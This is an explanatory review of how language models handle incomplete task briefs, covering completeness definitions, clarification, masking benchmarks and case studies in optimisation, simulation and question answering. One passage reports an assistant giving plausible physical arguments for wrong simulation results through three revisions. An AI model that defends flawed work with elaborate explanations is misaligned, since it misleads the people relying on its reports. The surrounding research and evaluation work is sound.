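# Missing information in brief task descriptions given to language models, and how clarification recovers it

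## What can a brief task description leave out?

A large language model is a program that produces text, code or mathematics in response to a request in ordinary language. People tend to describe tasks to it in a few sentences, which often leave out something the task depends on, such as the aim, a cost or a rule the answer must respect. A short description with such a gap is called a brief, and the missing fact is called an omission. In a comprehensive specification, by contrast, the writer tries to state everything the task needs at the start. Before a model can compute an answer, it must turn the words into a definite problem with variables, rules, constraints and an objective. An omission can cause an error in this step, called formalization, and that error carries through to the answer however well the model works afterwards.

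Suppose a shop owner asks for the shortest route that starts at the depot and takes a courier to every customer once, and attaches a table of distances. The request looks complete. But does the courier have to come back to the depot? If c₁, c₂, …, cₙ is the order of the visits and d is the distance between two places, a round trip has the length

d(depot, c₁) + d(c₁, c₂) + … + d(cₙ₋₁, cₙ) + d(cₙ, depot)

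and a one-way run has the same length without the last term. The constraints differ as well. On a round trip exactly one leg enters and one leg leaves every place, the depot included. On a one-way run no leg enters the depot, and no leg leaves the final customer, whoever that turns out to be.

The best route can depend on whether the courier has to return to the depot. Suppose one customer is 1 km west of the depot and another is 3 km east, on a straight road. A round trip takes 8 km in either order, so a model that assumes a return has no reason to prefer either one. If the courier stops work at the last address, going west first takes 5 km and going east first takes 7 km. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the courier's return in *Ask Before You Optimize* as an example of what they call premature formulation, in which the model settles the point by itself, the constraints change, and the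 user never learns that there was a choice.

### Omission, ambiguity and contradiction

Omissions are easy to confuse with other faults in a description. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system must do. A description is ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation, contradictory if some of its statements conflict, and incomplete if it leaves the response undefined for some class of inputs or situations.

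A small programming task, writing a function that computes the volume of a triangular prism, shows what happens when a description is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Without the word "triangular", the model assumed that the caller would supply the area of the base, which made the function useless. When the description used the ambiguous phrase "three-sided form stretched across a distance", the model computed the area of a triangle and ignored the stretching. A contradictory version mixed a request for code with a request for a written formula, and the model returned both.

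A sentence can be both ambiguous and incomplete. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, discuss the question "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" The place names are ambiguous, since there is a Venice near Los Angeles and a Paris in Texas. The question also omits the means of transport, and no word in it points to the gap. A careful reader can spot an ambiguous word and ask about it, but can notice an omission only by already knowing that the task needs the missing fact.

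Much of the research uses "ambiguous" both for wording with more than one meaning and for omitted information. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls its programming tasks ambiguous, although its annotators made them purely by deleting text, so the gaps are omissions.

### Missing values and missing rules

The mildest omission is a missing value. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" becomes "What is the weather?" A weather service still takes a place name and returns a forecast, so only the name is missing. Similarly, if the courier's table lacks a distance, a modeller can write down the whole problem with a symbol for that distance and fill in the number later. But if the objective or a rule is missing, the modeller does not know what to write for that part of the problem.

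| Absent from the brief | In the courier's case | Effect on the mathematical problem |
|---|---|---|
| A number | The distance to one customer | None on the structure; a symbol waits for its value |
| The objective | Shortest distance, fewest vans or earliest finish | A different quantity to minimise |
| A rule | Whether the courier returns to the depot | Different constraints, and one more or one fewer term in the length |
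| The force of a rule | Whether a delivery window is strict, or lateness merely costs money | A constraint, or a penalty in the objective |

Whether a brief lacks a number or a rule depends on what it does contain. A request that mentions "the van's capacity" without a figure lacks a number, but one that never mentions capacity may lack a rule, because the modeller cannot tell whether any limit exists. Some facts that seem to be missing are implied. Ge and colleagues point out that a production plan with 15,000 available hours implies an upper limit on production, whereas a demand of 1,000 units does not specify whether the factory must meet it exactly or may deliver some of it late.

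Outside optimisation the categories are looser. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) study agents, which are language models that carry out work through software tools. They sort what an agent needs into goal, context and constraints. One of their briefs names a file but gives no hint of what to deliver. Another omits which sales data are authoritative and how to submit the report, and a scheduling brief omits the ban on opening certain material. For programming, *ClarEval* (2026) covers missing goals, missing premises and vague terms, while Fang and colleagues distinguish ten kinds of gap, including tie-breaking, units, rounding, whether a range includes its endpoints, and what to return when no solution exists. Undefined terms and unstated output formats are the most common in their collection.

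Those lists reflect what researchers chose to take out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what people leave out unprompted. It draws on two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a report with citations. In 176 of the 203 cases where a researcher's opening and final queries could be compared, the final query contained information that the opening one lacked. The missing information included scope (a period, a place, a population) in 45% of those 176 pairs, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%; about a fifth of the pairs lacked more than one type. The sample of three people is small, and the method misses needs that never occurred to the researcher, because it catches only what someone thought to add after seeing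 an answer.

### A definition of completeness

Since no description states everything, a usable definition of "complete" has to separate the gaps that matter from those that do not. Ge and colleagues offer one for optimisation. Let P be the text the model has so far, the brief plus any answers from the user. Let B(P) be the set of plausible ways of filling in what P leaves open. Each such completion c leads to a formulation, the mathematical problem that formalization produces, and φ(P, c) is the structure of that formulation: its objective, constraints and decision variables. The description is formulation-complete if and only if

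|{ φ(P, c) : c ∈ B(P) }| = 1

that is, if every plausible way of filling the gaps leads to the same structure. If plausible completions lead to two structures or more, the description is formulation-incomplete.

The courier's request is incomplete because it doesn't say whether the courier must return to the depot. The route could be a closed tour that returns there or an open path that ends elsewhere. Adding "the courier ends the day at the depot" rules out the open path and, if nothing else is unsettled, makes the description complete.

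If the description includes that sentence but omits the distances, completions will supply different distances but all lead to the same closed-tour problem. The set still has one member, so the description is formulation-complete, even though nobody can compute a route from it. The definition does not cover missing numbers, so meeting it is not enough for a user who needs an actual route.

Whether a description is complete also depends on which completions count as "plausible". Almost no description is complete if far-fetched completions count, such as a courier who may skip customers at will, but nearly every description, including the courier's, is complete if only the most common reading counts. No formula settles this, and Ge and colleagues rely on a screening procedure and human auditors to decide which gaps count.

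### Why people omit things

People can usually leave details out when they ask each other to do something. Stoica and colleagues explain that this works because speakers rely on context they share with the listener and expect a question if something is unclear. Someone who buys the household's milk every week knows which brand to get, and a guest sent on the same errand will ask. A model often lacks this context, as the guest does, but is not in the habit of asking.

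People may also leave out details because writing less takes less effort. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, connect short instructions with the "principle of least effort", a tendency in human behaviour that George Zipf described in 1949. They cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues, who hired people to reproduce complete instructions through a chat interface. The participants revealed the entire instruction only 34% of the time. They were working from the full text, so they are unlikely to have left details out because they didn't know the task.

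In other cases the person does not have the fact, or has it but does not realise the model needs it. Wen and colleagues note that people turn to research agents with questions they cannot yet formulate, sometimes because they lack the vocabulary of the field. Huang and colleagues mention lack of time as well as lack of domain knowledge. The shop owner certainly knows whether the courier comes back, so a quick question recovers that fact. But the owner may never have considered whether a late delivery is forbidden or merely expensive. Answering a question about lateness would then require a decision, and a draft plan that shows what strict punctuality costs might be more helpful.

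### Assume, ask, look up or correct

A model can fill a gap in a task description by assuming a value or rule. The assumption is silent if the model neither asks about it nor tells the user. Ge and colleagues still record a silent assumption if a model announces that every route returns to the depot as though the user had settled it, but not if the model lists the point as unresolved. Stoica and colleagues recommend that models declare what they have assumed. An answer that gives the *flying* time from Venice, *Italy*, to Paris, *France*, lets the reader see at once if the model has planned the wrong journey.

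The model can also ask the user a clarifying question to obtain a missing fact before it answers. Or it can look the fact up in a file, a database or the rules of a profession. For example, a soldier told to report at 11:00 knows from military convention that this means the morning. Looking things up works for distances and conventions, but it helps little with a preference the user has never recorded.

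The last option is for the model to produce a draft and a person to fix it. Each cycle of checking the draft and supplying or correcting information is called a refinement round. This approach spares the user questions about details the model got right, but it depends on the user noticing the errors. The shop owner would spot an unwanted line back to the depot on a map, but might well miss the same error in a page of equations.

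Recovery means getting the omitted fact through interaction, so that the final task matches the intended one. A lucky guess can also produce the right task, but it isn't recovery, so Ge and colleagues give credit only when the model raised the specific point before it declared itself ready. A catch-all question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" gets no credit.

### From search engines to language models

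Research on clarifying questions grew out of work on search. Aliannejadi and Crestani (2019), in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, trace it back to a 1987 system by Croft and Thompson that acted as an expert intermediary for the searcher. Their own dataset includes the query "dinosaur", which people type for different purposes, and they found that one well-chosen question could more than double how often the top result was relevant. In question answering, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, found that over half of the Google queries they sampled were ambiguous. They listed every reading with its answer, and *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) replaced the list with a question to the user. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, showed that two language models of the GPT-3 family rarely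 asked about ambiguous questions and answered them wrongly instead.

### Masking and simulated users

Kuhn and colleagues also needed a way to measure clarification, and they combined two methods that later studies have developed further. The first is masking, which means deliberately removing facts from a complete task to create a brief whose missing parts are known. They took trivia questions with known answers and made one detail vague, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" The second method is a simulated user, a program that has the full task and answers in a person's place. They used a second language model, with the original question in its prompt, to answer whatever the tested model asked.

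Researchers use simulated users because human participants are slow and expensive, and their replies vary, which makes a test hard to repeat. In *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation*, Sekulić, Aliannejadi and Crestani (2022) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to answer clarifying questions from a description of what an imaginary searcher wanted. A simulated user like this always has the answer and never quits out of impatience, so it makes clarification look somewhat more effective than it would be with real people.

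Ge and colleagues built OR-Clarify, a collection of optimisation tasks, to test whether a model can recover missing information. They split each complete task into single facts. The business setting and numerical inputs stay visible, so the collection tests for missing objectives, constraints and assumptions, but not missing numbers. They discard any candidate fact that the visible text already implies, and a fixed pseudorandom procedure hides roughly half of the rest. A simulated user answers only the question the model asks. A judge then uses a fixed rubric to decide from the finished conversation which hidden facts the model recovered. The collection has 100 cases with 178 hidden facts, and even the best off-the-shelf model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, recovered all the important ones in only 58% of runs.

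Other studies divide the information differently. Laban and Hayashi cut a complete instruction into pieces and have the simulated user release at most one per turn. One arithmetic problem opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and later turns reveal how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and the fact that some melt. Huang and colleagues don't use a simulated user. A model that asks a question gets no reply, and they estimate how much an answer would have helped from the same system's results on the complete task.

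Masking can produce briefs that sound unnatural or still reveal the hidden fact. Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 write their altered descriptions, and five reviewers judged that 85% were natural and 93% contained the intended fault. The team repaired the rest by hand. Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to distinguish their artificial briefs from the researchers' real first queries. It was right 58% of the time in one trial and 54% in the other, little better than chance, which suggests that the wording was realistic. It is harder to establish whether a random procedure hides the same facts that a hurried person would leave out.

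Masking allows a controlled comparison because the intended task never changes. Fang and colleagues run each model on the complete requirement, on the masked one, on the masked one with a chance to ask questions, and on the masked one with the right questions and answers already attached. The same hidden tests score the code in all four conditions. A lower score in the third condition than in the fourth suggests that the model asked poor questions, because the two conditions differ only in who chose the questions.

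Single attempts can mislead, so many of these studies repeat each run and report reliability, meaning how consistently repeated attempts at the same task succeed. Huang and colleagues point out that a system that succeeds in one of three attempts at every task has the same average as one that succeeds in all three attempts at a third of the tasks and never at the others. Only the second system has tasks that a user could hand over without checking.

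## What happens when the same problem is described briefly and in full?

Researchers can measure how omissions affect formalization by giving a model a brief and a comprehensive description of the same problem, then counting the corrections each draft needs before it matches the intended task. One group has done this for planning under deep uncertainty. A quantity is deeply uncertain when nobody can say how likely its possible values are, so modellers test plans against many values instead of a best guess. *LLM-assisted initial problem conceptualization in decision-making under deep uncertainty* (Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for a person and a language model to turn a plain description into a running simulation. The group tried it with ChatGPT-5 on a polluted lake and an electricity market, and other common models did slightly worse. In 2026 the group ran both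 cases with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, a quick-answering model from OpenAI, and described the electricity market both briefly and in full, with four runs for each description.

### The electricity market

An energy company considering an investment in wind power wants to estimate what a wind producer would earn. Five producers sell into the market. Three use conventional sources such as coal, one uses solar and one uses wind. Once a day, the market settles sales for each hour of the next day. For every hour, each producer bids a quantity of energy and the lowest price it will take. The operator accepts bids in merit order, cheapest first, until supply covers demand. The price of the last accepted bid is the clearing price, which every accepted producer receives, while any producer that asked for more earns nothing.

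The wind producer has to promise its energy a day ahead, before it knows how hard the wind will blow. Let c be the clearing price, x the quantity it has promised (zero if its bid fails), G the energy it really produces and q the penalty for each missing megawatt-hour. Its revenue for the hour is

c·x − q·max(0, x − G)

Suppose the producer promises 300 megawatt-hours, the price is $55 per megawatt-hour and the penalty is $80 per megawatt-hour of shortfall. If the wind yields only 250 megawatt-hours, the producer receives $16,500, pays a $4,000 penalty and keeps $12,500. Without the penalty, it would keep all $16,500, including payment for energy it never produced, so a producer in the simulation could make reckless promises without losing money.

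The comprehensive specification covers all of this. It makes demand and the wind producer's output random, each with a fixed average and spread. The conventional producers offer steady quantities, but their prices are random, with averages and spreads that are deeply uncertain because their bidding strategies are unknown. A formula gives the solar producer's output for each hour of the day.

The brief description keeps the five producers, the daily bidding, the merit order and the company's aim. It omits how to compute demand, how the producers behave and the penalty for a shortfall. It requires a simulation that accounts for "uncertainties" without specifying any. These gaps are mostly missing rules rather than numbers, since even the comprehensive specification uses symbols for most quantities and the researchers chose the values later.

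### Four steps with a person checking

In the first step, formalization, the language model follows a fixed prompt to turn the description into a simulation model and list its parts, including the decisions, objectives, constants, random quantities, deep uncertainties and rules for how the system changes. It then describes the problem from the perspectives of different parties, here the wind producer and a regulator who sets the penalty. After combining those perspectives into one model, it writes the program in Python.

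After each of the first three steps, a researcher went through a checklist adapted from a standard format for describing simulation models:

- the purpose, the scope and the patterns the system should show;
- the entities in the system and the variables that describe its state;
- the "design concepts", meaning the objectives, random quantities, constants and uncertainties;
- the processes and the order in which they happen;
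- the interests of the different parties, and whether their versions fit together.

If an item failed, the researcher wrote a prompt describing the discrepancy and the model redrafted its answer, which counted as one refinement round. A draft passed once it contained every component in the comprehensive specification and nothing that conflicted with it. The same standard applied to both descriptions, so a draft made from the brief one had to match a specification the model had never seen.

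The researchers checked the Python program with tests instead of the checklist. Unit tests checked single calculations, such as the wind producer's profit and penalty. A property-based test checked that the program obeyed the merit-order rule whatever the bids were. A scenario test ran the whole program with fixed settings and compared its behaviour with that of a reference version.

The team chose the Instant model partly for its speed and partly because the slower version, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, kept adding components that were not in the description. This choice probably affected the results for the brief, because the Thinking model would have left fewer blanks in its first draft and perhaps made more assumptions that a person would have had to remove.

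### Restoring what the brief left out

In the run the researchers describe in detail, the first draft from the brief lacked a demand function, a description of how the producers behaved and a penalty for a shortfall. It failed the checks on design concepts and on processes. The researchers then sent three prompts, one for each omission.

The draft still failed because ChatGPT now listed some of the constants as deeply uncertain, on the grounds that they might shift in the long term. The researchers told it to correct this, and the next draft passed. Both descriptions mention "short-term and long-term scenarios", so another modeller might reasonably have included long-term shifts. The researchers treated this as an error because they had already decided which quantities were fixed, not because a fact was still missing.

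The group listed the market's components by type, counted how many the model identified correctly, and averaged the counts over the four runs. The bottom row adds up the group's figures for each type.

| Type of component | In the intended model | First draft, comprehensive specification | First draft, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions (the wind producer's quantity and price) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rule for clearing the market | 1 | 1 | 1 |
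| Random quantities | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Constants | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Deep uncertainties | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Objective | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The solar producer's quantity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 28 | 8 |

After refinement, the drafts from both descriptions contained all 29.

The gap between 28 and 8 makes the two texts look more different than they are, because the list counts every parameter separately. Six of the eight deep uncertainties are the average and spread of the prices for each of the three conventional producers. A single prompt about how producers bid could therefore restore many components. The missing objective probably also results from another omission. The brief description states that the company wants to estimate expected revenue, but nobody can write the intended revenue formula without knowing about the penalty.

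ChatGPT also filled some gaps correctly by itself, identifying five of the six random quantities even though the brief contains no probability distributions and doesn't indicate which quantities vary.

### How many rounds it took

The next table gives the average number of refinement rounds at each step. The lake problem had only a comprehensive specification.

| Step | Market, comprehensive specification | Market, brief | Lake, comprehensive specification |
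|---|---|---|---|
| Formalization | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Separate perspectives | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Combined model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Python program | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

With only four runs for each description, the individual results can be worked out from the averages and spreads. At formalization, every run from the brief needed more correction than any run from the comprehensive specification. Two runs from the brief took four rounds of correction and two took five, while three runs from the comprehensive specification took one round and the other took none.

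Over the whole procedure, the brief description needed about six rounds per run and the comprehensive specification just under three. Almost all the extra rounds came at formalization. Once the researchers had restored the missing facts, the model had much the same material in both cases, and the later steps took similar numbers of rounds.

### Errors that a full description did not prevent

Formalizing the comprehensive specification also caused problems. The specification describes the averages and variances of demand and wind production as constant, but in the run the team describes, the first draft omitted this, and a researcher had to ask for the correction.

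In the lake problem, a town profits from industry and farming that pollute a nearby lake. Let X be the amount of pollution in the lake in a given year. The amount in the following year is

X + a + X^q / (1 + X^q) − b·X + ε

where a is the pollution from the town, ε is natural pollution and b is the rate at which the lake cleans itself. The fraction describes pollution that the lake recycles into its own water, and the exponent q controls how sharply this recycling increases. Past a certain threshold, recycling outpaces removal and the damage becomes irreversible.

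The description defines the threshold as the level at which recycling equals removal, so its value depends on b and q. When q is 2, the threshold is about 0.54 if b is 0.42 and about 0.33 if b is 0.30. ChatGPT's first draft listed the threshold as a constant, and judging by the averages, it got this component wrong in three of the four runs. A planner who used that draft would have applied the same threshold to lakes with very different removal rates. The description was complete, and one correction fixed the draft.

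The programs also contained errors. In the lake run the team describes, the code looked for an uncertain parameter among the constants, searched for the threshold within unsuitable bounds, and set up the random natural pollution incorrectly. Fixing these errors took three prompts.

In the electricity market, both descriptions say that an accepted producer must supply its full quantity. The programs made from the brief and full descriptions both broke this rule by cutting back bids priced exactly at the clearing price when accepted supply exceeded demand. The researchers treat this as a failure to implement a complicated mechanism. But ChatGPT may have followed common practice instead of the text, since many real electricity markets buy only part of the last bid they need. If so, stating the rule from the start did not stop the model from replacing it.

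### What the comparison measures

The perfect score after refinement follows from the procedure, because the researchers compared each draft with the comprehensive specification and sent corrections until the two matched. A component could still be missing at the end only if they overlooked it or gave up. The number of rounds is more informative. A handful was enough, which means that ChatGPT could take in the missing rules and keep them, with minor errors, through the remaining steps.

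The researchers also did the hardest part themselves, which was to notice each omission and supply the answer they already knew. In the formalization prompt, they did not ask the model to look for gaps or ask the user questions. The checklist gives some help to a person who doesn't know the answer by reminding them to check constants and uncertainties, but it doesn't identify a specific omission, such as an energy company's missing penalty for undelivered power. In *MarkovSim*, Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026) instead give the model a checklist and have it ask an engineer for whatever is missing.

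The brief may be easier for the model than an ordinary client's would be. The team meant it to represent people unfamiliar with this kind of modelling, but it uses expressions such as "day-ahead spot market" and "merit-order process". It reads like an expert's summary and explains the central mechanism clearly. A client who also left out the merit order would have given the model a much less definite problem.

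The number of rounds depends on how much a person puts into each message. The researchers supplied the three missing facts in three separate prompts, although they could have used one. If the other runs went the same way, most of the difference between 4.5 and 0.8 rounds comes from that decision. The count also leaves out the work of writing the comprehensive specification. Someone who knows the whole problem may spend as long writing it down at the start as making three corrections later, and the researchers did not record anyone's time.

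The similar results at the later steps are encouraging, but they come from only four runs per description. That sample is too small to distinguish between averages of 1.5 and 1.3 rounds for the Python program. The group's graphs of the finished market simulations can't show a difference either, because they pool the programs made from the brief with those made from the comprehensive specification. The study could easily have missed a small loss of reliability from receiving the facts over several messages.

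The experiment therefore estimates the extra effort for one brief, one market and one model. It does not give a success rate for briefs in general, and the lake adds nothing to the comparison because the team never tried a brief version of it.

### When the person does not have the answer

Refinement can't restore a fact that nobody in the conversation has. Monks, Harper and Heather (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Past Research*, encountered this limit when they rebuilt two hospital simulations from published articles. The simulations follow individual patients as they arrive, wait for beds and leave. The team were all experienced modellers but didn't have the original programs, so they turned the articles into detailed prompts for the free version of the chatbot Perplexity and added features one at a time.

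The article on stroke wards had a detailed appendix, and the rebuilt model reproduced its published results in the experiments the team ran. Monks was also an author of that article, which may have made the description easier to interpret. The original model of a critical care unit used the hospital's own pattern of arrivals for planned surgery, but the article did not print it, so Monks and his colleagues substituted a standard distribution given in the article as an alternative. Their model then had more arrivals and a fuller unit than the original.

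The critical care model had passed all 28 of the team's tests, and a second modeller had rebuilt it with results that agreed to two decimal places. Both versions used the same substitute for the missing distribution, so their agreement could not show whether the substitute was wrong. Only the comparison with the published figures revealed a problem, and someone building a new simulation has no such figures. The team believes the missing distribution explains the difference but cannot confirm this without the original data.

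The study also shows that the number of prompts needed can vary even when the target stays the same. The second modeller started from the first modeller's prompts but needed 36 instead of 26 for the critical care unit and 57 instead of 41 for the stroke wards, nearly 40% more in both cases. This was mostly because Perplexity wrote different code the second time and the old prompts no longer fitted it. An average over four runs by one team could shift by a similar amount if another team did the runs.

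A person may also lack the knowledge to recognise that a draft is wrong. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a researcher with a background in electrical engineering who set out to simulate the growth of graphene, a very thin form of carbon, on copper foil in a furnace. The researcher had never studied fluid mechanics or used the simulation software, and worked with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which was later replaced by GPT-5.5. Prompting for the complete simulation all at once never produced one that reached a stable solution, so the researcher built it in six stages and checked each against independent calculations.

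Even so, one draft had gas entering the furnace at 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and the researcher found the error only after 13 further prompts. Another draft left out the factor that slows growth as graphene covers the foil. This and related mistakes made the foil fill up about 200 times too fast. The assistant gave plausible physical arguments for the wrong results through three revisions, which made the explanation more elaborate but did not restore the missing factor.

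The researcher also worked through the stages with four instructions drawn from the scientific literature. These specified details at the start, such as the correct equation for gas transport and the need to track how much of the foil was covered. The final stage then needed 91% fewer prompts with GPT and 64% fewer with Claude. Some of the drop may come from practice or from the change of GPT version, since this was one researcher working on one simulation. Even with the instructions, some simulations still looked plausible but had incorrect physics, and unchecked values were still carried over from earlier stages.

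## How much does a missing detail cost when the model simply answers?

Someone who accepts a model's first answer gets none of the corrections that the researchers made to the electricity market. To measure how much an omission worsens that answer, a study needs two scores, one for the answer to the brief and one for the answer to a complete version of the same request.

Researchers make such pairs in two ways. They can start with an incomplete question and add the missing detail. The original question is then realistic, but whoever rewrites it may add more help than was missing. They can also remove a detail from a complete request, which is called masking. Masking cannot give the answer away, but the removed detail may be one the model can easily work out.

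### Writing the detail in

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) took the first approach in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, using four standard sets of factual questions. They drew 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions (real Google searches), HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and used all 824 from FRAMES, whose questions take several steps to answer. A language model then labelled each question as fully specified or underspecified. Underspecified questions include those that omit a detail, such as "what's the capital?" with no country, and those with ambiguous names or vague standards like "the best smartwatches".

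The team tried ten models as the classifier and chose Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its labels matched existing ones on 71% of 855 test questions, about half of which were underspecified, and on 77% of another 150 that a linguist had reviewed. It classified 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of the FRAMES questions as underspecified, with the other two sets in between.

Those shares are rough because the classifier was often wrong, and the one for FRAMES may be too high. One flagged question asks who was King of Siam during the sixth-deadliest single-day terrorist attack in US history. The classifier's stated reason was that sources may rank attacks differently. But the question is hard mainly because the reader has to identify the attack first, not because it leaves out information.

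GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all the questions without any supporting documents. In every set, both did significantly worse on the questions labelled underspecified. Those questions could just be about more obscure facts, so the researchers had each model rewrite them and gave the rewrites to the other model to answer. The table shows how closely the words of the answers matched the answer key, where 100% is a perfect match.

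| Question set | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |

On a second measure, in which a language model judged whether the answer agreed with the key, all eight scores rose by 3 to 24 points.

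These gains overstate how much the missing details matter, because the rewriting model could see the correct answer. It was told to write a question that this answer would settle "without dispute". The researchers therefore call their result an upper bound. They found little word overlap on average between the answers and the rewritten questions, but some rewrites contain strong hints. One original question asks what "colloquial umbrella" Rutgers and many Ivy League schools fall under, and the expected answer is "colonial colleges". The rewrite asks for a category based on their founding "during the colonial period". The rewritten Siam question names the attack and its date, so the model no longer has to work out the first step.

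Other rewrites changed the question to match the answer key. GPT-4o answered the question in the study's title with Leicester City, but the answer key has Manchester City. GPT-4o's answer was reasonable, because the Championship is the second tier of English football and Manchester City play in the first. When the question was changed to refer to the Premier League, the first tier, GPT-4o gave the expected answer. The score rose in this case because the rewrite fixed a mismatch between the question and the key.

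The team did not apply the same rewriting to the fully specified questions. If they had, any rise in those scores would have given a rough idea of how much the models gain from hints alone.

### When the detail is in a picture

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 86,052 questions that people had posted with an image on nine Korean websites, including general question-and-answer, gaming and programming forums. They removed unsuitable questions, questions that older models already answered well, and questions that did not need the image, which left 653. A language model marked each answer against a checklist based on a reply from the forum.

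GPT-5.1, with access to web search, rewrote every question to state what the original had left implicit, and three people checked the rewrites. For example, one original question was "How do I remove this?", posted with a photo. The rewritten version was how to remove the metal fitting left on a ceiling after taking down a white hook.

All six models the team tested on both versions did better on the rewritten one. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of them. The team tried web search only with the first two.

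| Model | Original | Original with search | Rewritten | Rewritten with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2 | – | 43.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5 | – | 56.7 | – |

Choi and colleagues conclude that search cannot compensate for what users leave unsaid, because the original questions with search still scored lower than the rewritten ones without it, but the difference is only about two points. Search alone improved GPT-5's score by roughly four-fifths as much as rewriting did, and GPT-5 Mini's by three-quarters as much. Search helped GPT-5 much less once the question was rewritten, so it had probably been supplying some of the context that rewriting adds.

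The rewriting also made the task easier by identifying things shown in the image. GPT-5.1 had to write a question that someone could answer without seeing the image, and it could use the forum's answer to work out names. In one case, a player had posted a screenshot and asked whether there were more dragons besides "those 3 baby dragons". The rewrite names the game, *Genshin Impact*, and the character who sets the task. Another player might recognise both from the screenshot, so the asker may not really have omitted them. The rewrite therefore helps a model that is poor at recognising images, which may partly explain why GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, gained the most.

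The gains were smaller in English. On 100 questions from the Stack Exchange forums, the four models in the table improved by 3.2 to 6.6 points. GPT-5 Nano gained 3.2 points, compared with 21.7 on the Korean questions. The researchers think the Korean questions depend more on local knowledge that the models lack.

### Taking the detail out

The weather question without a city comes from *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, which used masking. The researchers started with 575 complete requests that a model could carry out with software tools, such as a weather or translation service, and deleted by hand values that the tools needed. This produced 599 incomplete requests, because a request with several such values could be masked in more than one way.

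GPT-4o judged whether each final response solved the task, by a majority of five votes. The researchers also asked the tested models whether the request contained enough information. The last column of the table shows how often the models replied "no" or "I don't know" when a value was missing.

| Model | Passed, complete request | Passed, value missing | Noticed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 31% | 42% |
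| GPT-4o | 68% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 54% | 40% | 8% |
| Llama 3 405B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 70B | 31% | 29% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 14% | 2% |

For four of the six models, the missing value cut the pass rate roughly in half. Noticing the gap did not by itself help a model pass. Claude noticed far more gaps than GPT-4o but passed slightly less often, partly because a model that answered "no" skipped the task. Skipping is a sensible response to an impossible request, but the pass rate counts it as a failure.

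When they could ask a person for help, Claude and GPT-4o both passed 61% of the incomplete requests. This is close to their results on the complete requests, so the missing values probably caused most of the loss.

Masking prevents the answer from leaking, but the grading here may have been too generous. GPT-4o judged each response from the user's request and the tools' output, apparently without being given the value the researchers had deleted. It could therefore pass a plausible response that differed from what the original request asked for.

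Wen and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments on deep research agents by grading every report against the complete query. They tested two open agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and a newer general model, GPT-5.4, with search tools. Removing a query's scope significantly lowered scores for most agents and question sets. So did replacing a technical term with a looser one, such as "pain relievers" for NSAIDs, a class of anti-inflammatory drugs. Removing preferences usually made less difference. However, only 150 queries contained preferences, compared with 477 that limited their scope, so the study could more easily have missed an effect.

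Even when the researchers removed all three kinds of detail, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not change significantly for either of the two agents they checked, DR Tulu and GPT-5.4. A report may therefore answer a broader or different question even though its citations are as sound as usual.

In most runs, the agent gave no sign of noticing the omission. The agents chose more search terms that came from neither the query nor anything they had read, which suggests they filled the gaps from their training. In some runs the agent stated an assumption before going ahead, but in three of the four conditions these runs lost more than those where it gave no sign of noticing. The stated assumptions may not have caused the extra loss, since a missing detail large enough for the agent to notice may also be harder to guess.

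### Why some omissions cost nothing

Models sometimes succeed without the missing fact. In the tool experiment, they responded that they had enough information and then completed the task correctly on 13% to 33% of the incomplete requests, depending on the model.

Suppose the user has a value v in mind and the model fills in a guess g. Let p(v) be the probability that a user who writes this brief means v, and let L(g, v) be the loss if the model uses g when the user meant v. The expected cost of the guess is

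Σ p(v) · L(g, v)

where the sum runs over every value the user might have meant. A correct guess has no loss, so the cost is close to zero if nearly everyone who writes that brief means g. In that case the default is obvious. The cost is also zero if the loss is zero for every value the user might plausibly mean, because then the fact does not affect the result.

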